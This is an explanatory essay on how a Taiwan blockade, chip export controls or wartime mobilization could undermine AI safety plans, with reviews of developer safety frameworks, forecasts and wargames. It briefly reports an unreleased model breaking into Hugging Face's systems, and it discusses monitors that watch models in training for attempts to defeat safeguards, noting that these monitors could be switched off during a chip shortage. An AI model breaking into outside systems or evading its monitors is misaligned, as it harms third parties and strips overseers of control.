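# Geopolitical shocks and AI safety plans: a Taiwan crisis, chip export escalation and wartime mobilization

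## What is a geopolitical shock to an AI safety plan?

A geopolitical shock to an AI safety plan is a sudden act by a state, such as a blockade, a war or an export ban, that takes away something the plan depends on. AI companies, governments and independent researchers publish these plans to describe what they or others should do to prevent very capable AI from causing a catastrophe. The plans deal mostly with how to train, test and release AI models. Carrying them out requires chips, staff and some freedom from government orders, and a state can interfere with all three.

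Suppose a developer intends to test a new model thoroughly before releasing it next year. Its safety plan reserves a fifth of the chips due to arrive over the year for those tests. In March the Chinese navy blockades Taiwan, where the chips come from, using armed force to stop ships travelling to and from the island, which is an act of war. Deliveries stop, so the chips reserved for testing don't arrive. The developer keeps the chips it already has, but paying customers are using nearly all of them. Somebody has to decide whether to take chips away from customers, run fewer tests or postpone the model. The plan doesn't cover that decision, because its writers assumed the chips would arrive.

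China has not blockaded Taiwan. It regards the island as its own territory, a claim that Taiwan's elected government rejects, and in June 2026 it began what it calls "law enforcement" patrols off the east coast. In August, Taiwan's navy and coast guard practised escorting a merchant ship into port past a simulated blockade, their first joint drill of this kind, according to MarineLink's *Taiwan Holds Anti-Blockade Naval Drill* (2026).

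### Transformative AI and nearcasting

These plans usually prepare for transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Because readers kept taking the definition to mean something smaller, Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. Those measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did in response to the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Transformative AI would therefore be a far larger change than business writers tend to mean by a "fourth industrial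 revolution".

Planning for transformative AI is hard because nobody knows when it will arrive or what the world will look like by then. In 2022 Karnofsky proposed nearcasting, which means answering the strategic questions as if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. He held the world fixed mainly to make the questions concrete. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he compared the method to asking where a ship is pointed now before asking where it will end up. One begins with the situation that is easiest to picture and then asks how the picture might be wrong. His other reason was that the sooner transformative AI comes, the less the world will have changed, so a nearcast fits best in the cases where people will have the least time to think.

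Karnofsky then developed his nearcast into something close to a plan in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*. An imaginary company, Magma, has good reason to believe that it can build transformative AI within a year, and expects to have more than six months but less than two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system. Magma uses that time to work on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) and security, make deals with competitors and share selected findings with other cautious companies, while an imaginary international agency monitors everyone. Karnofsky kept to these two actors "for concreteness and simplicity" and left relations among the world's governments mostly as they are. Governments enter late in the scenario, when Magma and the agency may urge them to suppress a dangerous project that nothing else will stop, by cyberattack or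 the threat of military force if necessary.

Much of this rests on conditions that a government could end. Magma needs enough computing power to keep its lead, freedom to make deals with competitors, and findings that nobody has classified, so that it can exchange them. A continuity assumption holds that chip supply, politics and company control will stay roughly as they are while a plan runs. Nearcasts include one by design, which is reasonable as a first step, and Karnofsky left for later the question of how reality might diverge. A blockade would change several of the nearcast's assumptions at once. A follow-up by other researchers, *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, lists among its open questions how likely those assumptions are and how Magma's strategy would change if some of them varied.

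### How an AI chip reaches a data center

Compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models, comes from specialized chips, and the route from idea to data center is long. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) between them describe it in roughly these steps:

1. Design. A company such as Nvidia works out the circuits and turns them into a detailed blueprint, which takes a year or longer for a leading chip. Its engineers draw the blueprint to suit the manufacturing process of a particular factory.
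2. Fabrication. The factory, or fab, prints the blueprint onto discs of very pure silicon called wafers. Workers and machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a kind of stencil, etch away the exposed pattern and start again with the next layer, through hundreds of steps. For the leading AI chips this is the work of TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company.
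3. Memory. Separately, two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that can feed a processor with data fast enough to keep it busy.
4. Advanced packaging. TSMC sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.
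5. Assembly. The finished package goes onto a board to make an accelerator, accelerators go into servers, and servers go into racks in a data center.

A shortage at any one step in the chip supply chain delays the rest. Epoch AI found that packaging was the tightest step in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory became the tightest after TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. The memory shortage is likely to last through 2027. A country with its own fab can still depend on other countries for other steps. TSMC now produces wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona, but all of those processors still cross the Pacific for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*.

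The supply chain also delays the effect of a shock. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that processor wafers are made about 12 weeks before the finished chips are sold, and that the lag is about 8 weeks for memory and packaging. When the blockade in the opening example begins, many of the chips due next quarter are therefore half-finished wafers stuck behind it. The developer would notice little in the first days and feel most of the effect by the second or third month. Ordering elsewhere would not make up the shortfall in time, because another company's fab uses a different process and the designers would first have to adapt the chip to it.

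A government can also break the same supply chain with export controls, which are rules that forbid the sale of certain goods, software or technology to other countries, or require a license for it. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024. Then a new round of US export controls effectively closed the Chinese market. The controls applied to Samsung even though it is a South Korean company. Chinese buyers lost their supply, while four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) bought nearly all the world's output of this memory in the second half of 2025.

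### Three marks of a shock

The term "geopolitical shock" is useful only for events that are sudden, are caused by a state, and break a condition on which an AI safety plan relies. Plenty of bad news for AI companies does not meet these criteria.

"Sudden" means faster than the people in charge of a plan can rework it, so the threshold in days depends on what they have to change. A month's warning is enough time to rewrite a policy document but almost no help in finding another source of chips.

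The definition requires a state because states have intentions and powers that accidents lack. A government can prolong a disruption, repeat it, or lift it in return for a concession. It can also give orders to companies and classify research. Other governments will respond with similar measures.

The idea of a broken condition comes from an older literature on planning. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), James Dewar described a method he and others developed for the US military and later used with companies, universities and a water district. Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends on it, and vulnerable if future events could overturn it. Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable cause the worst surprises, especially when nobody has written them down. In late 2000, applying the method to a manufacturer's plans revealed the assumption that the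 economic boom was permanent. The head of planning was surprised and agreed that it would be prudent to think through a downturn, but the market turned before that work was finished. Dewar's remedies include signposts (warning signs chosen in advance) and hedging actions (preparations in case an assumption fails).

Because this mark refers to a particular plan, the same event can be a shock to one developer and a nuisance to another. The memory controls were a shock to any Chinese plan that counted on foreign memory and, if anything, a help to American ones. On January 14, 2026, President Trump signed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and it took effect just after midnight. The tariff was abrupt, but it exempts chips for use in US data centers, according to Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority*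 (2026). A developer with its data centers in the United States therefore lost nothing that its safety plan needed.

### Three borderline cases

In December 2025, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) set a tariff on Chinese semiconductors at zero percent, to increase on June 23, 2027 (*Notice of Action*, 2025). A state is the cause, and a high enough rate could upset a budget, but eighteen months is time to renegotiate contracts and revise a plan, so this tariff is a cost to manage rather than a shock. However, the notice leaves the new rate open, and USTR promises only to announce it at least 30 days ahead. A prohibitive rate announced at the last moment would be much closer to a shock. The January tariff could also be followed by higher rates. The Federal Register text of the proclamation describes a possible second phase, after trade negotiations, with broader tariffs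 on semiconductors at a "significant" rate and relief for companies that invest in American production.

An earthquake can be as sudden as a geopolitical shock, but it isn't one, because afterward everyone wants the fab running again and no government has a motive to prevent it. On July 28, 2026, an earthquake in Kumamoto, Japan, reached the top of the Japanese intensity scale, and TSMC evacuated the staff of its fab there. The fab was fully back to normal a week later, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026). Earthquakes in Taiwan have cost the company more. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* puts the losses, net of insurance, at about NT$3 billion in the second quarter of 2024 and NT$5.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025. The same report warns that a natural disaster could disrupt production for a prolonged period, and a bad enough one would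 deprive a developer of chips as thoroughly as a blockade. A reserve of chips would help in either case, so the difference between the two hardly matters for surviving a chip shortage, though it matters a good deal for the other problems a hostile state brings.

The naval drill is the hardest of the three cases. At five in the morning on October 14, 2024, China announced an exercise around Taiwan called Joint Sword-2024B, without prior notice. Taiwan counted 153 Chinese aircraft and 34 ships that day, and the drill included practice for a blockade of key ports. It was over by six in the evening, and activity around the island was back to its usual level the next day, according to the Washington think tank CSIS. Although a state acted suddenly, no condition of any AI safety plan broke, so in hindsight the drill was not a shock. But at seven in the morning nobody outside the Chinese government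 could have been sure of that, because the opening hours of a drill and of a blockade may look much the same. It is better to treat such an exercise as a signpost, because the people carrying out a plan would soon lose patience if it reacted to every drill as though it were a blockade.

### Shocks that AI causes and shocks that it does not

China's claim to Taiwan is older than the AI industry, and a war over the island could have nothing to do with AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that most AI forecasters overlook this and assume any such war would be largely about AI. War could come before the governments involved have thought much about very advanced AI. The essay accepts that forecasters may leave such "exogenous shocks" out of their models, as long as they say so and estimate the probability of a shock if it is significant.

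AI might also help cause a shock. A government that believes its rival is about to pull decisively ahead has a reason to strike at chip supply or data centers while it still can.

A war with causes other than AI could come in any year, even while transformative AI is still far off, and specialists on China and its military are best placed to judge how likely it is. A war provoked by AI would tend to come late, when the technology is visibly close and a company in Magma's position has the least slack. AI developers have no influence over a territorial dispute, but what they build and announce, and how their governments talk about it, can affect whether a rival feels cornered. The two kinds of war can also overlap, since leaders may first grasp what AI could do for them during a war that began over territory.

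### Compute, control and secrecy

A shock can reach a safety plan by way of the developer's access to compute, the government's control over the developer, or secrecy.

The shock in the opening example affects the plan through access to compute, which a shock does not always reduce for everyone. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* expects a conflict to slow AI progress overall but is unsure which side would come out ahead, since China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute. It also raises the possibility of a settlement in which the United States loosens its export controls, which would leave Chinese developers with more chips than before the crisis.

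A government can take control of how chips are used without moving them. In a wartime mobilization, officials might tell a company which models to build, whom to serve first and when to release. The compute reserved for safety tests would still exist, but the company would no longer decide how to use it. A chip shortage makes such orders more likely because it gives the government a reason to ration chips. The orders stem from a wider change called securitization, in which a government comes to treat a technology mainly as a matter of national security. According to the same essay, if that happened to AI during a war, the likely results would be secret state projects, attacks on fabs and data centers, and "little room for safety research".

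Secrecy does less visible damage, by keeping safety researchers at different companies from learning from each other's failures. Magma's strategy in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* depends on that learning. Karnofsky expected that information about how to avoid misaligned AI would often overlap with information about how to build powerful AI, and he hoped that companies would decide case by case what to share and with whom. A government at war is unlikely to be so selective. If it classifies information about how to build powerful models, it will also classify much of the information about how to make them safe.

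## Do published AI safety plans and forecasts allow for such shocks?

Published AI safety plans and forecasts mostly do not allow for such shocks. The safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI contain no instructions for a war, a blockade or a loss of chips, nor does Google's procedure for assessing and accepting risk. Independent researchers tend to plan for differences in how fast AI advances or how willing governments are to act. Forecasters mention Taiwan more often, but usually as the place where China strikes back after falling behind in AI.

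### Frameworks that branch on capability

An AI developer's safety framework sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These frameworks already include planned actions that apply only if a specified event happens. That event is nearly always a change in what a model can do.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is a clear example. Google defines "Critical Capability Levels", each the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route, such as a cyberattack. It also sets alert thresholds, which indicate that a model may reach one of those levels before the next full assessment. When a model passes an alert threshold, staff and outside experts assess how close the danger is and draw up a response, usually tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up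 a trained model) and limits on how people can use it. An alert threshold is a signpost, and Google could use the same method to add one for a naval blockade.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar design. OpenAI tracks its models' capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model.

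Competitors' actions are the main outside events that can change a developer's obligations. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI admits this publicly, stays more protective than that company and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The company still promises to delay its own work in some circumstances, such as when it has a model able to automate AI research and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one.

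A blockade could trigger that promise by accident. If it cut off chip supplies to Anthropic's closest competitors while Anthropic's own data centers kept running, Anthropic might have the clear lead that obliges it to slow down until it can make a strong argument that its model is safe. But it would need good evidence about the competitors, which would be hard to get if their governments had made their work secret.

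| Framework | Provision for losing chips | Who makes the decisions | What outsiders see | War, Taiwan or export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | A risk report every 3–6 months, with redactions | Export controls, as a reason for redactions |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse them | Test results for major releases, with redactions | None |
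| Google, April 2026 | None in its risk process | Google's own governance bodies | Outside experts take part where Google finds it appropriate | None in its risk process |

### What the frameworks take for granted

Safety work uses a lot of compute. After a serious incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models in training, using automated systems that look for attempts to steal data or defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed for this monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the compute being monitored. At that rate, a developer with 1,200 chips for running AI agents would use 1,000 for the agents' work and 200 to monitor it. If a blockade stopped deliveries, the developer could gain 20 percent more working capacity overnight by switching off the monitors, while no supplier could offer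 nearly as much. None of the frameworks reserves a share of compute for safety in a shortage.

A chip shortage could also make one of Anthropic's warning signs less reliable. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled its pace for reasons that probably include automation. In July 2026, the company clarified that steady or slowing progress does not meet the pace criterion, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools, because other factors might continue to offset the acceleration.

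A chip shortage could do this. During a blockade, AI systems might be doing most of the research while the lack of hardware held overall progress to its old rate. The doubling would then appear only after the chips came back, when Anthropic would have the least time to respond. The rule about replacing staff would still apply, but Anthropic would have lost one of its two ways of noticing the change.

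The frameworks also depend on companies being free to stop. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It did this after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A government that wanted Astra for a war might not have allowed the pause or the hold.

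Anthropic's policy comes closest to providing for wartime secrecy. It allows the company to redact its public risk reports to comply with export controls or national security restrictions. If a report on a model that can automate AI research leaves out facts a safety researcher would need, Anthropic promises to have outsiders review a much fuller version. But Anthropic still withholds from these reviewers anything the law forbids it to share. If a government classified the relevant research, Anthropic could comply fully with its policy and outsiders would still learn very little.

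These omissions are defensible. Anthropic describes its policy as only one part of its approach to safety, and Google limits its framework to severe risks from model capabilities. A developer's purchasing department may well have a plan for chip shortages and no reason to publish it. The frameworks are therefore weak evidence of how well prepared the companies are, but better evidence that no public commitment settles whether a company would first cut the chips used for safety tests or those serving paying customers.

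Developers revise these documents quickly. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. In May, OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements, which sorts risks into cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, follows a model from research through internal use to public release. These revisions address what models did or might do, and a revision made after a blockade would come too late to secure any chips.

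### Plans from researchers

Google DeepMind's 2025 research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, lists "approximate continuity" among its assumptions. This means that AI capabilities will not jump far ahead while compute and research effort grow gradually, so researchers can test their methods on each generation of models before the next one arrives. The assumption makes no prediction about political events and could remain true during a war. If a blockade halved the growth of compute, for example, the assumption would imply slower AI progress.

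Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organization Apollo Research, wrote *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) for a world in which AI can do the job of a top AI researcher within a few years. His priorities include keeping models' written reasoning legible to humans, monitoring what models do and protecting their weights from theft. A short timeline leaves fewer years in which a war could break out, but also less time to recover from one. A two-year interruption could run past the end of a three-year plan, while a twenty-year plan would leave time to recover.

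Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organization, comes nearest to a plan with political branches. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts the possibilities by how much will there is to act:

- In Plan A, there is enough will for a strong international agreement to slow down.
- In Plan B, the US government works to give American developers more time for safety.
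- In Plan C, the leading company is willing to spend its lead on safety, without much help from the government.
- In Plan D, that company does not take the danger very seriously, and a small number of concerned employees do what they can.

A war over Taiwan could move the world from one of these plans to another. It would probably rule out Plan A for a while, since the agreement would need China, and it might make the US government more open to something like Plan B. Greenblatt's scheme would help people in an AI company recognize that their situation had changed. It would help them less with a chip shortage, because political will to act on AI safety could rise just as deliveries from Taiwan stop.

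### Taiwan in AI 2027

The best-known forecast that includes Taiwan is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, a fictional American company races a Chinese project, and China's leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that they consider this because the United States has so much more compute. The same essay describes a later scenario in which China blockades the island in 2034 after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development.

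Both scenarios treat a Taiwan crisis as a consequence of the AI race. That is coherent and more than the company frameworks offer. But neither scenario includes a war with causes other than AI, which could come much earlier in the timeline.

The timing matters for the ending of *AI 2027* in which things go well, where OpenBrain discovers that its most advanced model is misaligned and has enough of a lead to slow down and fix the problem. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a post written during the 2026 war with Iran, imagines a war over Taiwan alongside those in Ukraine and Iran. A commenter on the post asked Kokotajlo's team to revise their compute forecast for the case in which the United States loses its supply of Taiwanese chips. The commenter argued that if the United States and China ended up with about the same compute, neither would have "a lead to burn" when its model turned out to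 be misaligned.

Another participant thought that a world war would set back both countries by ending trade between them and possibly destroying their power grids. Both comments are brief, and neither includes a model. Still, the comment about the lead identifies a load-bearing assumption in Dewar's sense, because the good ending requires one side to be comfortably ahead, and a war could change that without any action by the AI industry.

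### War as one factor in ten

One forecast from before *AI 2027* did estimate the chance that war would interrupt AI progress. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) considered AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at no more than the cost of a human. They listed ten conditions for such AI to arrive by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied the results to get 0.4 percent. Five conditions are technical or industrial, such as finding the right algorithms (60 percent) and getting the running cost low enough (16 percent). The other five require avoiding particular interruptions. They gave a 70 percent chance of avoiding an interruption from war, with an invasion of Taiwan as their leading example.

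The remaining 30 percent covers any war, not only one over Taiwan, that would delay this kind of AI past 2043 in a world where the technical work is otherwise going well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought such a world would be more dangerous than today's, because countries without the technology would expect their exports and military strength to collapse and might attack. They also noted that sanctions could shut down most AI chip production even if an invasion of Taiwan led to no wider war.

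Critics objected to the multiplication. The product of ten probabilities will nearly always be small, and it is correct only if every condition is necessary and each probability takes full account of the other conditions. In practice, success in one area can make up for failure in another. Very efficient algorithms, for instance, would reduce the number of chips needed, so cost and chip production would hardly matter. As a simpler example, suppose a project succeeds if the total of five independent scores is above average, and each score is as likely to be high as low. The project has an even chance of success, but someone who required every score to be above average would put the chance at one in 32.

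Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this complaint. They replied that their conditions are general enough to cover many routes to the goal, and that they estimated each figure assuming the earlier conditions had been met. For example, they assumed that a world close to the goal would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. This answers the complaint in principle, but it is unclear whether anyone can estimate ten such figures in a row without slipping back toward ordinary pessimism.

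Progress since 2023 has made the forecast's overall estimate look far too low. The forecast gave a 40 percent chance that AI would learn skills fast enough, even if the right algorithms existed. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, by September 2026 OpenAI had a model that could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The robots and low price that the forecast's definition requires are still some way off, but its odds on software now look too low.

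The war factor does not depend on those odds, but it takes more percentage points off the overall probability as they rise. The top row of the table below uses Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' own figures. The other rows keep their figures for the interruptions but use higher, purely illustrative odds that all five technical and industrial conditions are met.

| Technical and industrial conditions all met | Overall chance with no risk of war | Overall chance with their war factor |
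|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (their figure) | 0.57% | 0.40% |
| 20% | 11% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 43% | 30% |

The risk of war lowered the 2023 forecast by less than a fifth of a percentage point, so ignoring it would have done little harm. For someone confident about the technology, the same factor lowers the forecast by about 13 percentage points. However, faster progress shortens the period in which a war could interfere. Spread evenly over twenty years, a 30 percent risk comes to about 1.8 percent a year, or 8.5 percent over five years, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the danger to grow as the technology came closer.

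### Leaving war out without saying so

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* uses the AI Futures Project as its main example of forecasters who leave out war without saying so. The project's "all-things-considered" forecasts don't mention a possible conflict. The label makes the example stronger, because an all-things-considered forecast is supposed to be the forecaster's final judgment after accounting for whatever the model left out. The forecasters may have allowed for war without writing it down, but a reader can't tell.

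The essay concedes that leaving out a war was reasonable when many people expected AI to take off in 2027, since a war unrelated to AI was unlikely to come first. The omission became harder to justify as expectations moved later. With one forecaster's median settings, the group's newer model has AI fully automating coding in 2031 and reaching superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo objected in the comments that these dates gave a misleading picture of what he and his colleagues expected, and the essay now attributes the later dates to only some of them. His objection doesn't address the missing war, so that criticism still stands. A forecast can answer it simply by stating its assumption, as Karnofsky did in his nearcast when he said he was holding the rest of the world fixed and explained why.

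Flagging the assumption lets readers correct for it themselves. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2034 if there is no war. A reader who thinks that war has a 25 percent chance of coming first, and that it would lower the figure to 30 percent, can combine the two cases to get 45 percent (0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 30). But if the forecaster's 50 percent already allowed for war, this calculation would count the risk of war twice.

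The correction in this example is only five points, which is small compared with the disagreements among forecasters. A safety plan can't average the two cases this way, because the developer will either have the expected chips or not. The least certain number in the example is the 30 percent chance of transformative AI if war comes. The essay calls for new forecasts of AI progress in wartime, and the earlier discussions it cites were already more than two years old.

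## How likely is a Taiwan crisis before transformative AI, and could AI bring it on?

The chance that China invades Taiwan within the next four years and before transformative AI arrives is perhaps one in ten. The chance of a full blockade over the same period could be as high as one in four. Both estimates are rough, because nobody knows how soon transformative AI will arrive and forecasters disagree widely about blockades. AI probably does little to make China's leaders want Taiwan more, but it gives the United States more reason to fight over the island.

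### Four kinds of crisis

China has at least four ways to move against Taiwan beyond the pressure it applies now:

- Quarantine. Chinese coast guard ships inspect vessels bound for Taiwan and turn some of them back, and China calls this law enforcement in its own territory. Von Sydow (2024), in *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, describes a version from the research organization RAND in which China diverts only sensitive cargo and leaves the rest of Taiwan's trade alone. China would be betting that the United States won't step in.
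- Blockade. China uses armed force to stop traffic. The campaign that Chinese military texts describe goes well beyond stopping ships and includes missile strikes, air strikes and cyberattacks.
- Seizure of outlying islands. Taiwan governs several small islands, and some of them, such as Kinmen, lie just off the Chinese coast. China could probably take one quickly, but doing so might harden opinion in Taiwan and push it closer to the United States.
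- Invasion. Chinese troops land on the main island and try to occupy it.

Taiwan's leading fabs are all on the main island, so losing Kinmen would not by itself interrupt the supply of AI chips and would matter to an AI developer mostly as a warning.

One kind of crisis can turn into another. The Hoover Institution expects that a blockade could begin as customs inspections, supposedly to keep weapons off the island. A crisis could also start without Beijing deciding to start it. To study what China would lose in a conflict between 2026 and 2030, the German Marshall Fund (2026) used a scenario in which Chinese ships and aircraft surround Taiwan after a series of deadly clashes at sea and in the air.

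Analysts disagree about whether a quarantine could work. The Lowy Institute's *How Beijing could throttle Taiwan without firing a shot*, published in October 2026, presents it as a way for China to strangle the island while avoiding an act of war. A week later, the Australian economist John Quiggin replied that the idea has no legal basis. President Kennedy called his naval cordon around Cuba a "quarantine" in 1962 because a declared blockade would have been an act of war, and the label worked only because the Soviet Union didn't want a war either. If ships ignore a quarantine, the coast guard must either let them pass or use force, and using force would make it a blockade.

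China has already tried this, according to Quiggin (2026), in *China's last best hope for conquering Taiwan has already failed*. During the patrols that began in June 2026, its coast guard demanded cargo lists from ships bound for Taiwan and told them to submit to inspection. Taiwan told shipping companies to ignore the demands and indicated that it would resist any boarding. China did not press the demands further, and trade continued.

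That is good evidence that demands alone don't stop trade. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if China seized a ship, because the patrols never went that far. In the scenario used in the blockade wargames described below, commercial traffic to Taiwan stops after China boards and seizes several ships, and shipowners might well react that way.

### What the wargames found

In a wargame, teams make each country's decisions and a set of rules determines the results. Researchers for CSIS have published two large sets of wargames about Taiwan, one on an invasion and one on a blockade.

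For *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran 24 wargames of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games covered three to four weeks of fighting, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. The designers based some rules on history, such as using the Normandy, Okinawa and Falklands landings to estimate how fast China could land troops. They based others on published weapons data. An interceptor fired from a ship had a 70 percent chance of stopping an incoming missile, so a ship that fired two had a 91 percent chance (1 − 0.3 × 0.3).

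Many of these numbers could be wrong, so the designers played their most likely scenario three times and varied the assumptions in other games. One important assumption was that a common American cruise missile, built for targets on land, could also hit ships. The United States expected to have about 3,650 of these missiles in 2026, compared with about 450 of the anti-ship model.

The invasion failed in most of the war games. We Are The Mighty's *What countries will defend Taiwan?* reports that Taiwan lost its autonomy in only two scenarios, one where it fought alone and one where the United States helped but its Pacific allies stayed neutral. Even when the invasion failed, the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would fail, but at a high cost* reports that about 3,200 American and 10,000 Chinese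 troops died or went missing in the most likely scenario. These results assume that Taiwan resists. If it surrendered before American forces arrived, their strength would make no difference.

The blockade games are more relevant to chip supply. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) reports on 26 games set in 2028. In 21 of them, the designers fixed how far each side would escalate, from coast guard boardings to missile strikes on the Chinese mainland and American bases, which let them compare the levels. In the other five, the players decided how far to escalate. After each weekly turn, a model calculated how much cargo had reached Taiwan and how that affected the island's economy.

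In the blockade wargames in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Taiwan ran short of energy first. Its natural gas lasted about 10 days, its coal 7 weeks and its oil 20 weeks. If no ships got through, electricity production fell to 20 percent of normal in the ninth week, enough only for emergency services. Taiwan's forces could defeat a blockade by China's coast guard and other nonmilitary ships. But once China used submarines and mines, it sank 40 percent of the ships heading for Taiwan unless American forces joined the fight. American convoys usually kept the island supplied, often with heavy losses. In one game they restored full electricity production within 20 weeks, but the United States and Taiwan lost more than a hundred merchant ships.

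Two of the five games without fixed limits ended in general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. In an earlier article, Quiggin asked why, if a blockade inevitably leads to all-out war, China wouldn't start the war immediately and keep the advantage. The other three games stopped short of general war, so that outcome was not inevitable for these players. But five games are too few to give a reliable rate, and players don't have to live with the consequences of their choices.

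Neither study estimates how likely an attack is. The games suggest that both an invasion and a blockade would be a serious gamble for China, which is a reason to expect neither as long as Chinese commanders see the odds the same way. Companies that buy chips could lose their supply even if Taiwan were successfully defended. In the invasion games, a successful defense still left Taiwan with a damaged economy and without the electricity that fabs need to run.

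### What forecasters expect

Most published forecasts cover only one kind of crisis. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, casens (2022) asked *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* In mid-November 2025 the pooled forecast was 10 percent for an invasion before 2028. Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) had a forecast of 40 percent for a blockade before 2030 and 70 percent before 2035, but it had drawn only 90 forecasters, compared with 886 for the invasion question.

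Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, gave higher odds of an invasion. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, written between mid-2025 and mid-2026, quotes Manifold odds of 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. Its author thought 22 percent was a little high and had bet against it.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives the lowest estimate, even though it covers the most events. The consensus forecast was a 1 percent chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island between late November 2025 and late May 2026, and China did none of these things.

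The expert surveys that von Sydow reviewed are older. In a 2022 CSIS survey of 64 China specialists, 52 percent thought China was likely or very likely to use force short of an invasion in the next ten years, and 8 percent thought it was likely or very likely to invade. These figures are shares of experts, not probabilities, and CSIS did not define "likely" numerically. In a 2023 survey, 354 international relations scholars estimated the probability that China would use force against Taiwan within a year, and their median answer was 10 to 19 percent.

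The table converts the numerical forecasts to yearly rates, as if each risk were spread evenly over its period.

| Forecast | When made | Event counted | Probability | Roughly, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| casens on Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale invasion | 10% before 2028 | 5% |
| Manifold | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Invasion | 22% by end of 2027 | 10–15% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale blockade | 40% before 2030 | 12% |
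| RAND Forecasting Initiative | November 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island | 1% in six months | 2% |
| Scholars' survey, in von Sydow | 2023 | Any use of force | 10–19% in one year | 10–19% |

Forecasters disagree widely about a blockade. At the Metaculus rate, a blockade alone would have about a 6 percent chance of starting in any six months, six times what the RAND forecasters gave for a blockade, an invasion and an attack combined. Some of the gap may be because forecasters expect the danger to grow later in the decade. But the blockade question has few forecasters, who won't learn for years whether they were right, so it probably deserves less weight than the others.

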